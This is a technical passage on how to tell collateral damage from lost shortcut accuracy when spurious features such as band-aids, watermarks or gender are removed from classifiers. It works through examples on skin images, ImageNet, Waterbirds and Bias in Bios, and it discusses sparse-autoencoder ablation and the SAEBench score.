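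Projection doesn't always do this much harm. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) pasted a microscope-like black circle onto melanoma images from ISIC2019, trained a ResNet50 and projected out the direction for the circle. On test images without the circle, the corrected network was 82% accurate, compared with 87% when the projection acted only on images where a detector found the circle. Since the selective version should leave most circle-free images alone, the five-point gap is a fair estimate of the damage. The same comparison gave 83% against 97% on images from inside the digestive tract, where the artifact was a timestamp, and 72% against 81% on chest X-rays, where it was extra brightness. These experiments removed one artifact instead of three and used a larger network, so they don't show which difference prevented a collapse like EfficientNet-B0's.

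### A missing artifact changes the mix of classes

Removing the images with the artifact also changes the class balance. Suppose a test set has 100 benign and 100 malignant lesions, and 40 of the benign ones and none of the malignant ones have a band-aid. The artifact-free subset contains 60 benign and 100 malignant lesions, so 62.5% of it is malignant. A network gains accuracy on this subset by leaning towards "malignant" predictions.

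This can produce a drop that looks like damage. Suppose the lesion points to the right class 60% of the time, for both classes. Among images without a band-aid, 0.375 × 0.6 = 22.5% are benign with a lesion that points to "benign", and 0.625 × 0.4 = 25% are malignant with a lesion that points to "benign". The best guess is therefore "malignant" whatever the lesion looks like, which is right for 62.5% of the artifact-free images. A network that ignores band-aids and follows the lesion is right for 60%. Removing the shortcut perfectly therefore lowers accuracy by 2.5 points on images that never contained a band-aid.

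The remedy is to compare the network before and after correction on the same images, and to average recall across the classes with equal weights. In the example, that average rises from 50% to 60%. Equal weights restore the even mix of benign and malignant lesions, so the absence of a band-aid no longer predicts the class. Using the same images matters because two subsets can differ in their mix of classes, so ResNet18's original scores of 83.3% without artifacts and 80.4% with them don't show that artifacts made skin images harder to classify.

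*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) uses skin images much like those in the example. Coloured calibration patches, stuck to the skin beside the lesion, appeared in 47% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. Malignant images made up 11.7% of the training set but 19.9% of the training images without a patch.

They trained a ResNet18 and then switched off the neurons in its last layer that responded mainly to the patch. On patch-free test images, accuracy fell from 92% to 90% for benign lesions and rose from 57% to 59% for malignant ones. The average of the two, weighted equally, stayed at 74.5%. But the test set had 3,158 patch-free benign images and only 821 malignant ones, so ordinary accuracy fell from about 84.8% to 83.6%. Someone looking only at ordinary accuracy would have concluded that the edit did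 slight damage. Changes of two points may also be just noise.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. Le and colleagues froze the network's weights and trained a mask to keep only the connections needed for a training set without the patched benign images. Accuracy on malignant images without patches then fell from 57% to 49%. They concluded that the removed connections had also held information needed to recognise malignant lesions.

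The class mix could also explain the lower accuracy on malignant lesions. In the original training data, lesions without a patch were more likely to be malignant. A network that stops using this clue should call fewer patch-free lesions malignant, which lowers accuracy on malignant lesions and raises it on benign ones. Benign accuracy did rise, to 93% according to the paper's chart or 99% according to its text. Using the chart's value, the equally weighted average of the two class accuracies falls from 74.5% to 71%, which suggests some damage. Using the text's value, it falls only to 74%, which leaves almost no drop to explain.

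### Artifacts that the labels missed

A subset selected as artifact-free can still contain artifacts if the labels used to select it missed them. The artifact labels that Rane and colleagues used for ISIC2019 mark 184 images with band-aids and 260 with rulers. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) checked the dataset again, looking for ink and dark corners by eye and for rulers with a detection network and manual corrections. They found 3,445 images with ruler marks, about 13 times as many as the earlier labels, along with 621 with ink and 9,187 with darkened corners or borders.

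The two groups may have defined a ruler differently, since Wegley and colleagues included isolated tick marks. But if their count is right and includes the 260 images already labelled, almost 13% of the images counted as ruler-free under the earlier labels contain a ruler. A network that uses rulers would gain shortcut accuracy on those images and lose it after a successful correction.

Even if the model went from right to wrong on every image with a missed artifact, accuracy on the supposedly artifact-free subset would fall only by those images' share of it. Missed artifacts could therefore explain ResNet18's 22.3-point drop only if more than a fifth of the subset showed an unlabelled band-aid, ink mark or reflection. Ink appears in about 2.5% of the whole dataset by the newer count, and it seems unlikely that band-aids and reflections make up the rest. Missed artifacts could, however, account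 for all of a drop of two or three points.

Pahde and colleagues describe a way to find images that contain an artifact but aren't labeled as having it. They score each image by how far its activations extend along the artifact direction, then rank the images so that a person can inspect those with the highest scores. For rulers, the top 1% of the images without a ruler label included some that did show rulers.

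Discarding every high-scoring image without inspection would be a mistake. Bareeva and colleagues found that some skin images without a reflection scored highly for the reflection artifact because they showed pale skin or white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. Projection changes these images most, so discarding them would remove the cases where collateral damage is most likely and make the correction look safer than it is.

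Even when one artifact is labeled perfectly, images without it can contain other shortcuts. Bareeva and colleagues sorted their images by band-aids, ink and reflections, so the images they treated as artifact-free could still contain rulers and dark corners. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) tested networks on small crops of images from the related ISIC 2018 dataset. Most of the crops showed only background skin or black border, yet the networks classified them better than chance, with about 63% accuracy on a class-balanced version of the dataset. On the original, unbalanced version, one network did slightly better on the crops than on the full images.

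Some of the accuracy lost on artifact-free skin images may therefore have come from other shortcuts, which the projection weakened by accident. Losing that accuracy would not be collateral damage in the sense of lost core features, and the skin results can't show how large this part was. The birds are better evidence because the experimenters controlled everything in the scene. In the ten-class test, the remaining background objects were random, so almost all of ResNet18's 93.3% accuracy must have come from the birds themselves.

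## Watermarks and timestamps: testing with the artifact added to every class

Researchers who work with photographs can edit the test images to gain some of the control that the makers of the synthetic birds had. They make a second version of every test image with the artifact pasted in. The two versions, called a *counterfactual pair*, show the same lesion or cat and differ only in the artifact. Every class then has as many images with the artifact as without it, so the artifact does not predict the label. The unedited versions are also a better test than an artifact-free subset, because they include every test image and so keep the original class mix.

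### Four outcomes for each pair

A classifier can be right on both versions of an image, wrong on both, right only with the artifact, or right only without it. Suppose a test set has 500 pictures of diseased bowels and 500 of healthy ones, and a timestamp appeared only on diseased ones in training. The table gives invented counts for the original network and three possible results of correcting it.

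| | Right both times | Right only with timestamp | Right only without | Wrong both times | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 580 | 60 | 300 | 60 | 88% | 64% |
| Honest removal | 875 | 5 | 5 | 115 | 88% | 88% |
| Incomplete removal | 700 | 40 | 180 | 80 | 88% | 74% |
| Damage | 690 | 10 | 10 | 290 | 70% | 70% |

In the original network, the 60 pairs that are right only with the timestamp show diseased bowels that the network misses without it. The 300 that are right only without the timestamp show healthy bowels that the network calls diseased when it is present. A clean removal nearly empties these two middle columns. Most of the 300 become right both times and most of the 60 become wrong both times, so the last group grows somewhat even without damage. Damage also empties the two columns, but it leaves 290 pairs wrong both times, far more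 than the 60 that were already wrong both times plus the 60 that depended on the timestamp. An incomplete removal leaves many pairs in the two middle columns, even though accuracy without the timestamp looks perfect.

The two accuracies alone can hide a dependence on the artifact, because the gap between them depends only on the difference between the two middle columns. A network with 180 pairs in each of those columns would be equally accurate with and without the timestamp, even though the timestamp would determine whether 360 of its answers were correct.

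An engineer can also use the counts to predict, before correcting anything, how far accuracy should fall on a correlated test set. Suppose every diseased bowel in the set has a timestamp and no healthy one does. The original network classifies 580 + 60 + 300 = 940 images correctly, or 94%. If the correction removes only the reliance on timestamps, accuracy should fall to about 88%, because the network no longer recognises the 60 diseased bowels it had identified only by their timestamps.

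*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) instead used two test sets of chest X-rays, one with a watermark on every image that showed a given condition and the other with a watermark on every image that did not. In the bowel example, these two sets would give accuracies of 94% and 58%. The 36-point difference equals the share of pairs in which the timestamp determines the prediction. Adding the timestamp to every image lowers accuracy by only 24 points, because gains on diseased bowels offset part of the losses on healthy ones. But the watermark is tied to the label in each set, so neither score alone measures the model's use of core features.

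### Comparing the same images before and after correction

Pairing also helps when comparing the original network with the corrected one. Suppose both classify the same n images, of which b go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by (c − b)/n. The standard error of that change, which is the typical error due to the choice of test images, is

√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

Images that both networks get right or both get wrong don't count toward b or c. With n = 1,000, b = 30 and c = 10, accuracy falls by 2 points with a standard error of 0.63 points. Testing the networks on separate samples of 1,000 images, with accuracies of 85% and 83%, would give a standard error of 1.64 points, because one sample may contain harder images. The same two-point drop could then easily be due to chance.

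McNemar's test uses only the images whose result changed. If the correction had no net effect, each of these 40 images would be equally likely to have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 trials. The test accounts only for chance in which images are in the test set. If the correction involves further training, its effect also varies between training runs, and measuring that variation takes several runs.

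### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and many of its training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues (2023) put a similar transparent watermark on every image in the validation set, which researchers commonly use as ImageNet's test set. The overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%.

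These figures only bound how many images fall under each of the four outcomes. Between 26.7% and 50.6% of the images are classified correctly only without the watermark. Among the 50 carton images, at least 20 are classified correctly only with it.

The watermark affected more than the carton class. Averaged over all images, it raised the probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" by 7.6 points, much less than the fall in accuracy, so many of the newly misclassified images probably went to other classes. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) supports this. The study added random strings of Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters or Arabic numerals to 998 ImageNet images. For each class output of 20 networks, it measured the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Chinese characters had by far the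 largest effect, raising the scores of carton and of other classes such as monitor, broom, apron and safe. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to them.

None of the original validation images of cartons has the watermark, so the watermark can't account for any of ResNet-50's 48% accuracy on them. The network's accuracy over all classes is 76%. Its accuracy on cartons may be lower because it learned to rely on the watermark, though cartons may also be hard to recognise. If projecting out the watermark lowers accuracy on cartons to 40%, the drop can't be lost shortcut accuracy. Removing the shortcut should, if anything, raise accuracy, because a missing watermark would no longer count as evidence against a carton.

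The same reasoning applies to any test set that lacks the correlation. A drop there means damage, unless it is noise or the correction has also weakened some other shortcut. Noise is a real possibility for cartons because eight points are only four images, and if the results for four images change, all four will change in the same direction one time in eight by chance. Accuracy on classes that resemble cartons, such as crates, may also fall a little when the network predicts "carton" more often, so a single class other than carton is a poor test for damage.

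Bykov and colleagues tested unit pruning under roughly these conditions. They kept the features of an ImageNet network, DenseNet-161, and trained a new last layer on CalTech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Leaving out the 0.5% of features that responded most to Chinese watermarks greatly reduced the new classifier's dependence on the watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. If Chinese watermarks don't predict the categories in CalTech-256, the classifier had no shortcut accuracy to lose, and the result is good evidence that pruning did little damage. The new last layer may have made up for some lost features by relying more on others, which could not happen if a finished classifier were pruned.

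### Corrections on medical images and heart traces

Pahde and colleagues tested several corrections on unedited data and on data with an artifact added to every class. In the training data, they added each artifact to only one class. They put the circle on 20% of the melanomas, the timestamp on 10% of the diseased endoscopy images, the extra brightness on 10% of the chest X-rays with an enlarged heart, and static noise on half of the heart traces showing a thickened left ventricle.

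They compared four corrections. Plain projection acts on every image, and reactive projection acts only on images where a detector finds the artifact. The other two train the network further. The activation penalty discourages the network from changing its answer when activations move along the artifact direction, and the image penalty discourages it from responding to the pixels the artifact covers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then on images with the artifact. VGG16 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, and ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

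| | Skin, circle | Endoscopy, timestamp | Chest X-ray, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, uncorrected | 85 / 25 | 97 / 67 | 83 / 53 |
| VGG16, projection | 42 / 58 | 78 / 88 | 77 / 78 |
| VGG16, reactive projection | 84 / 59 | 97 / 89 | 83 / 78 |
| VGG16, activation penalty | 82 / 64 | 96 / 95 | 83 / 82 |
| VGG16, image penalty | 82 / 73 | 97 / 96 | – |
| ResNet50, uncorrected | 87 / 28 | 97 / 62 | 81 / 44 |
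| ResNet50, projection | 82 / 59 | 83 / 92 | 72 / 76 |
| ResNet50, reactive projection | 87 / 60 | 97 / 92 | 81 / 76 |
| ResNet50, activation penalty | 86 / 76 | 97 / 96 | 82 / 79 |
| ResNet50, image penalty | 84 / 51 | 97 / 82 | – |
| ViT, uncorrected | 81 / 27 | 93 / 42 | 80 / 25 |
| ViT, projection | 81 / 30 | 93 / 43 | 80 / 32 |
| ViT, reactive projection | 81 / 30 | 93 / 42 | 80 / 32 |
| ViT, activation penalty | 81 / 31 | 93 / 42 | 80 / 31 |
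| ViT, image penalty | 77 / 59 | 92 / 54 | – |

The largest drop in accuracy on clean images is VGG16's, from 85% to 42% on skin lesions after plain projection. The experimenters inserted the circles themselves, so the absence of a circle in the clean test set gives no information about the diagnosis, and the network had no shortcut accuracy to lose there. Its 42% is also below the roughly 51% it would get by always answering "mole", so collateral damage is the only plausible explanation.

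The same network scored 58% when the circle was present, so it must have classified at least 16% of the images correctly only with the circle. The circle therefore still affected predictions after projection, but the network was now less accurate on clean images than on images with the circle, the reverse of the original pattern. VGG16 and ResNet50 show this reversal on endoscopy images too. Reactive projection avoids almost all of the loss on clean images and scores about the same as plain projection on images with the artifact.

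After reactive projection, VGG16 reaches 59% on skin images with the circle, still far below its 84% on clean ones. The circle may hide part of the lesion, but the same type of network reached 73% on these images with the image penalty, so hiding can't explain the 14-point gap between the two methods. That gap must come from incomplete removal, damage, or core features that the network never learned to use. The removal seems to have been at least partly incomplete, because the share of the network's response that fell on the circle in heatmaps only dropped from 45% to 21%. Counts by class would help test this, since an incomplete removal should leave false alarms for melanoma in particular.

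On chest X-rays, VGG16 scored 83% on clean images before projection. Afterward, it scored 77% on clean images and 78% on brightened ones. This resembles the damage row in the table of invented counts, because brightness no longer affects overall accuracy but both scores are below the original. Natural differences in brightness may also have predicted the diagnosis, for instance if sicker patients were X-rayed on different machines. In that case, part of the six-point drop would be lost shortcut accuracy.

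Projection and the activation penalty only partly removed the shortcut from ViT. With the circle present, they raised accuracy from 27% to only 30% or 31%. Neither changed clean accuracy, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the incomplete removal. The image penalty raised accuracy with the circle to 59% but lowered clean accuracy by four points, so it removed more of the shortcut and probably did some damage.

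On the heart traces, the uncorrected network's accuracy fell only from 96% on clean recordings to 94% on recordings with the noise. But its false positive rate for a thickened left ventricle, the share of patients without the condition whom it labels as having it, rose from 0% to 43%. The network screens for 23 conditions. If the published accuracy averages over all of them, a 43% error rate on one adds at most 43 / 23 = 1.9 points to the average error, which fits the two-point fall. Projection reduced the false positive rate to 2%, the activation penalty to 9% and the image penalty to 32%. All three left clean accuracy at 96%, but that average could also hide damage to a single condition. The share of patients with the condition whom the network still detects would be a better check.

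### When the edit changes more than the artifact

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, balanced the artifact between the classes in their test sets instead of adding it to every image. They also tested on clean images and images from other sources. Their correction acts during training. A teacher network first learns from a small set of images without the artifact. A student network then learns from the remaining images, which contain the artifact, while matching the teacher's predictions at several depths.

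The artifact was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square. The table shows results for detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays when the artifact matched the diagnosis in every training image. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Noise, balanced | Noise, clean images | Square in random places, balanced | Square, clean images |
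|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, trained without the artifact | 0.709 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.754 |
| Ordinary training | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.554 | 0.704 |
| Training with a teacher | 0.689 | 0.741 | 0.761 | 0.763 |

The reference model had never learned to use noise as a shortcut, but its AUC still fell from 0.754 to 0.709 when noise was present. The noise must have made the disease harder to see, and Boland and colleagues suspect that it spoiled useful texture. On skin images, it lowered the reference model's AUC from 0.811 to 0.749. The square had almost no such effect on either dataset. The student's shortfall on noisy X-rays can therefore be split in two:

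0.754 − 0.689 = (0.754 − 0.709) + (0.709 − 0.689) = 0.045 + 0.020

The edit accounts for 0.045, so only the remaining 0.020 can be due to the correction. A gap between images with and without the artifact is equally ambiguous. On skin images, the reference model never had a shortcut, yet the share of malignant lesions it detected differed by 41 percentage points between images with noise and images without. The student's gap was only 7 points. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut.

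The ordinary networks' accuracy on clean images indicates whether they had learned core features that a correction could preserve. The one trained with squares reached 0.704, so it had learned core features that the square overrode when present. The one trained with noise stayed at chance, so a poor score after removing its response to noise would not prove damage. Boland and colleagues assessed many of their comparisons with paired t-tests over five training runs, which account for variation between runs rather than the variation due to the choice of test images that McNemar's test addresses.

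A reference model is therefore the best check on whether an edit hides core features. Where none is available, researchers can add a control mark of the same size and opacity that predicts no class, and measure how much accuracy falls. Comparing accuracy losses across networks also gives a rough idea of how much the edit hides. Li and colleagues found that the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points, but lowered that of a much larger network, pretrained on 3.6 billion images, by only 3.1. The watermark evidently leaves most objects recognisable, though clutter may confuse a weaker network more easily.

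A pasted artifact can also look different from the natural one. A network may ignore a crisp digital timestamp but still rely on the blurred ones from real scanners, so a test on the pairs would make the removal look successful when it wasn't. To check for this, one can compare how far pasted and natural artifacts move the activations along the artifact direction, and test on whatever natural examples exist in each class. Varying the size, position and style of the pasted artifact also helps. Li and colleagues used the Chinese word for "shortcut" as their watermark instead of the name of a carton factory, and the networks still responded to it, so a watermark's presence seems to matter more than its wording. Judging likeness by eye is risky, though. Pahde and colleagues found that their networks responded mainly to the border of the circle on skin images, so a pasted circle with a soft edge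 might have had little effect.

The unedited image in a pair may already contain something similar to the artifact. When Pahde and colleagues applied their ranking method to clean images, some of the top-ranked images contained natural dark circles or timestamps. Correcting the model may then lower accuracy on the clean set by removing accuracy that came from the shortcut. Researchers can use the same ranking method to find the affected pairs and report results with and without them.

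If the artifact is already in the photograph, researchers can make the pair by erasing it. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), generative models increasingly produce such edits, and other models filter the results. An eraser may leave blur or an unnaturally smooth patch. If band-aids appear mostly next to benign moles, so will these traces, and a network could use them as a new shortcut. Researchers can check for this by running the eraser on images without band-aids from every class, at the places where band-aids usually are. If accuracy changes, the eraser itself is affecting the network. They can also train a small classifier to distinguish erased images from untouched, band-aid-free images of the same class. If it does better than chance on new images, the eraser leaves traces that a network might be able to use.

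*Peel, Don't Whack* also notes that any collection of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. The endoscopy images contain insertion tubes, mostly in healthy patients. If projecting out the timestamp also weakened the response to tubes, part of VGG16's 19-point loss on clean endoscopy images would be lost shortcut accuracy. A correction can also make a network rely more on another shortcut, as Li and colleagues observed, and that could hide damage by keeping clean accuracy high. To test for either effect, researchers would need a second set of image pairs, with and without the tube.

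## Waterbirds and biographies: comparing groups after units are removed

Researchers can compare groups directly, without editing images, if they know the shortcut's value for every test example and have enough examples in each group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for this kind of comparison in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds.

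In the training set, 95% of the landbirds are on land and 95% of the waterbirds are on water. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. In the test split, half of each bird type is on each background, so the background does not predict the bird. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds, so the four groups are not all the same size.

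### Three averages from the same predictions

Researchers can calculate average accuracy on Waterbirds by averaging over the test images as they are, reweighting the groups to their proportions in the training set, or giving all four groups equal weight. Sagawa and colleagues use the training proportions. The table shows all three averages, calculated from invented accuracies, for a network before and after an engineer removes some of its units. In this example, 23% of the test birds are assumed to be waterbirds, as in training.

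| | Original | Light muting | Heavy muting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99 | 96 | 90 |
| Landbirds on water | 80 | 92 | 84 |
| Waterbirds on land | 60 | 84 | 68 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95 | 90 | 76 |
| Average, training proportions | 96.9 | 94.4 | 86.4 |
| Average, test split as it is | 86.7 | 92.4 | 83.5 |
| Average, equal weights | 83.5 | 90.5 | 79.5 |

Light muting lowers the first average by about two and a half points and raises the other two by six or seven. The first average falls because landbirds on land make up 73% of it, while waterbirds on land make up only 1.2%. If accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 60% to zero, that average would drop by 0.7 points.

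Average accuracy shows the same insensitivity in real networks. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 for one pass through the data and got an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. They trained a second network to minimise the worst group's error, and it had nearly the same average accuracy, 93.2%, but a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%.

The four group accuracies are easier to interpret than any average. Under light muting, the two conflicting groups gain 12 and 24 points and the two aligned groups lose 3 and 5. Losing a shortcut should have this effect, although we would need a reference model to tell whether the aligned groups lost more than they had to. Going from light to heavy muting lowers accuracy in all four groups. Losing a misleading shortcut should not lower accuracy on conflicting examples, so the heavier muting probably damaged core features.

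If accuracy were plotted against the share of muted units, the average weighted by training proportions would first dip while worst-group accuracy rose, and then both would fall. With equal weights, both would rise before they fell. The engineer should compare each point on the curve with its neighbours as well as with the original network. Worst-group accuracy is still higher after heavy muting than in the original network, 68% against 60%, so comparing only those two would miss the damage done since light muting.

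### Muting the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations as many features, then reconstructs the activations from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, and the penalty keeps most features inactive for any one image.

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN 2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented a correction that removes such features. They trained an autoencoder on the activations that enter a classifier's last layer. Using a small set of images with known groups, they computed how strongly each feature's activity correlated with the shortcut's presence. They then set the most correlated features to zero, rebuilt the activations and passed them to the unchanged last layer.

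The labelled images came in equal numbers from all four groups, so a feature that responds only to the bird has no correlation with the background, and the ranking should not select it for removal. The ranking also worked with labelled images of only one bird type, where the label is constant and can't create such a correlation. The corrected ResNet50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.8% with 25 images from each of two groups, compared with 83.3% with 25 from each of all four.

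The next table shows the results of muting 1% of the features, with 200 labelled images per group. In the skin dataset, half of the benign lesions and 0.5% of the malignant ones appear with coloured bandages.

| | Worst-group accuracy | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 → 83.6 | 82.7 → 91.0 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 → 50.3 | 66.8 → 72.4 |
| Skin, ResNet50 | 33.5 → 74.8 | 71.6 → 83.2 |
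| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6 → 58.9 | 74.2 → 82.3 |

Ahsan and colleagues report that as the share of muted features grows, average and worst-group accuracy both rise sharply and then stay level until more than 70% of the features are off. They describe no stretch where the average falls while worst-group accuracy improves. Their test set has 100 images from each group, so the average weights all groups equally. This weighting probably also explains most of the gap between their uncorrected ResNet50's average of 82.7% and the 97.3% that Sagawa and colleagues report for a fully trained one, whose worst-group accuracy was lower, at 60.0%.

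An equally weighted average of group accuracies can rise even when the aligned groups lose accuracy. The two published figures for ResNet50 on Waterbirds are consistent with accuracy on landbirds on land having fallen from 100% to 83.6%, if both conflicting groups improved enough. A loss that large is unlikely, but only the separate accuracies for all four groups could rule it out. Even with those accuracies, a change of a few points would mean little, because a single image shifts its group's accuracy by a full percentage point.

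Many of the muted features may have been idle anyway, so the long level stretch is weaker evidence than it seems that core features survive heavy muting. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a language model and found that only 12% to 45% of the features were active at least once in a batch of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). If the image autoencoders are similar, muting 70% of the features could remove much less than 70% of the activity. Plotting accuracy against the share of activity removed would show whether it does.

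The rebuilding step needs its own control because the last layer receives rebuilt activations, which differ somewhat from the originals even when no features are muted. Passing the test images through the autoencoder without muting anything would separate the effect of rebuilding from that of muting.

### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested feature removal in a harder setting, where the training data contained no conflicting examples. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

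The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each autoencoder feature, the team estimated how much setting it to zero would change the classifier's error on the training biographies. They then read passages in which each of the 67 most influential features was active, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession. One of these responded to female-related words and made the language model more likely to produce "husband" and "née". They kept features such as one that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They then set the 55 features to zero (ablation) and, in one version, retrained the linear layer on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

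The table gives percentage accuracy on balanced data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that did not use gender would score 50% in that column.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
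| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Features ablated, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

Marks and colleagues published the first three columns, and the other two follow from them. For male professors and female nurses, an answer that is right about the profession also matches the gender. For female professors and male nurses, an answer is either right about the profession or matches the gender, never both. If a is the accuracy on aligned biographies and c the accuracy on conflicting ones, then

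profession = (a + c)/2 and gender = (a + 100 − c)/2

Adding and subtracting these gives a = profession + gender − 50 and c = profession − gender + 50.

An engineer whose test data resembled the training data would see only the aligned column, where ablating the features lowers accuracy from 99.3% to 92.5%. The reference model, a classifier trained on balanced data, reaches 92.4% on the same biographies, so the whole drop looks like lost shortcut accuracy. On conflicting biographies, however, the ablated classifier is 9.1 points less accurate than the reference model. It evidently still used gender a little, which helped it on aligned biographies and offset its weaker use of the core features there. Over all four groups, its profession accuracy is 4.5 points below the reference model's.

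Retraining the linear layer, which amounts to fitting a new classifier to the ablated activations, recovered all 4.5 points. The information about professions was therefore still available. If the damage had been lasting, profession accuracy would have stayed below the reference even after retraining.

Ablation left the worst group 15.9 points below the reference, and retraining recovered 13.0 of these. The remaining 2.9 points look more like leftover shortcut use than damage. The retrained classifier is 2.7 points better than the reference on aligned biographies and 2.5 points worse on conflicting ones, whereas a classifier that had lost knowledge of the professions should be worse on both.

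Retraining on such data is risky because gender still predicts every label, so the new weights could have relied again on any strong gender feature that the ablation missed. The gender column is a check on this, and its value fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%.

The correction in the neuron row seems gentler because it removed less. Marks and colleagues chose 55 neurons that affected gender accuracy on the balanced data and fixed each at its average value. This lowered accuracy on aligned biographies by only 0.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the feature ablation, but raised accuracy on conflicting biographies only to 52.3%. To match the reference, the classifier would have to lose 6.9 points on aligned biographies. A much smaller loss therefore suggests that the classifier still uses gender, unless it has also become better at using core features.

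### A single score for removal

In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues turned this procedure into an automatic benchmark for sparse autoencoders. A program replaces the human judge. It trains a second classifier to predict the unwanted attribute, finds the autoencoder features that influence that classifier most, and mutes a fixed number of them, between 5 and 500. It then measures how much better the original, biased classifier does on balanced data.

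*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains the scale. A score of 1 means that muting recovered all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and 0 means that it recovered none. As a formula,

score = (accuracy after muting − accuracy before) / (reference accuracy − accuracy before)

By this formula, the feature ablation on the biographies would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the retrained version would score 1.00. The benchmark does not retrain the classifier, so its score falls both for lasting damage and for losses that retraining could repair.

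The score also doesn't distinguish damage from incomplete removal. Suppose two corrected classifiers both reach a profession accuracy of 77.5%. The first has 98% on aligned biographies and 57% on conflicting ones, so it still depends heavily on gender. The second has 77.5% on both, so gender no longer affects its accuracy, but it recognises professions poorly. Both classifiers score 0.50, but reporting aligned and conflicting accuracy separately would show the difference without any new experiments.

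Incomplete removal may explain one of the benchmark's main results, that scores for most autoencoder designs fell as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders split a concept into several narrower features, so removing a fixed number leaves more of the concept in place. Scores generally rose with size only for Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together.

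In a later audit of the score, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) recommends against using the benchmark. He generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so he could build a perfect autoencoder for the most frequent ones. With ten features muted, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 muted, better autoencoders tended to score worse, and the rank correlation between the score and one measure of true quality was −0.64.

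The low score may be partly due to muting a fixed number of features. A perfect autoencoder needs only one feature for the shortcut, so muting ten also removes nine others, some of which the task may need. An autoencoder that spreads the shortcut over ten features would lose fewer useful ones. The low score would then reflect real collateral damage, caused by muting too many features rather than by a fault in the autoencoder.

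Scores also vary by chance, which makes comparison harder. Chanin ran the benchmark five times on one autoencoder and calculated that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.03 with ten features muted, or 0.09 with 500, before the difference is reliable. *Aligned Training* uses the same score to compare its training method with the standard one. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model, the standard method had a slight lead, which could be noise, when few features were active at a time, and it fell behind as more became active.

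### Shortcuts that can be restored

High worst-group accuracy shows that a classifier rarely follows the shortcut on the test images. But its activations may still contain the shortcut, and its last layer may still respond to it when it is stronger. Lu and Ji's test measures this by amplifying whatever remains of the shortcut.

They work with the activations h that enter the last layer. Within one class, such as landbirds, they average the activations for each background and take the direction from one average to the other. Before doing so, they halve the part of the activations that distinguishes the two classes, so that the direction reflects mainly the background. If u is this direction, scaled to length one, and μ is the average activation of the class, the amplified activations are

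h′ = h + βu uᵀ(h − μ)

This is the opposite of projection. With β = 2, their usual setting, an image's distance from the class average along u triples. The original last layer then classifies the amplified activations. If that layer doesn't use the shortcut, its predictions should hardly change.

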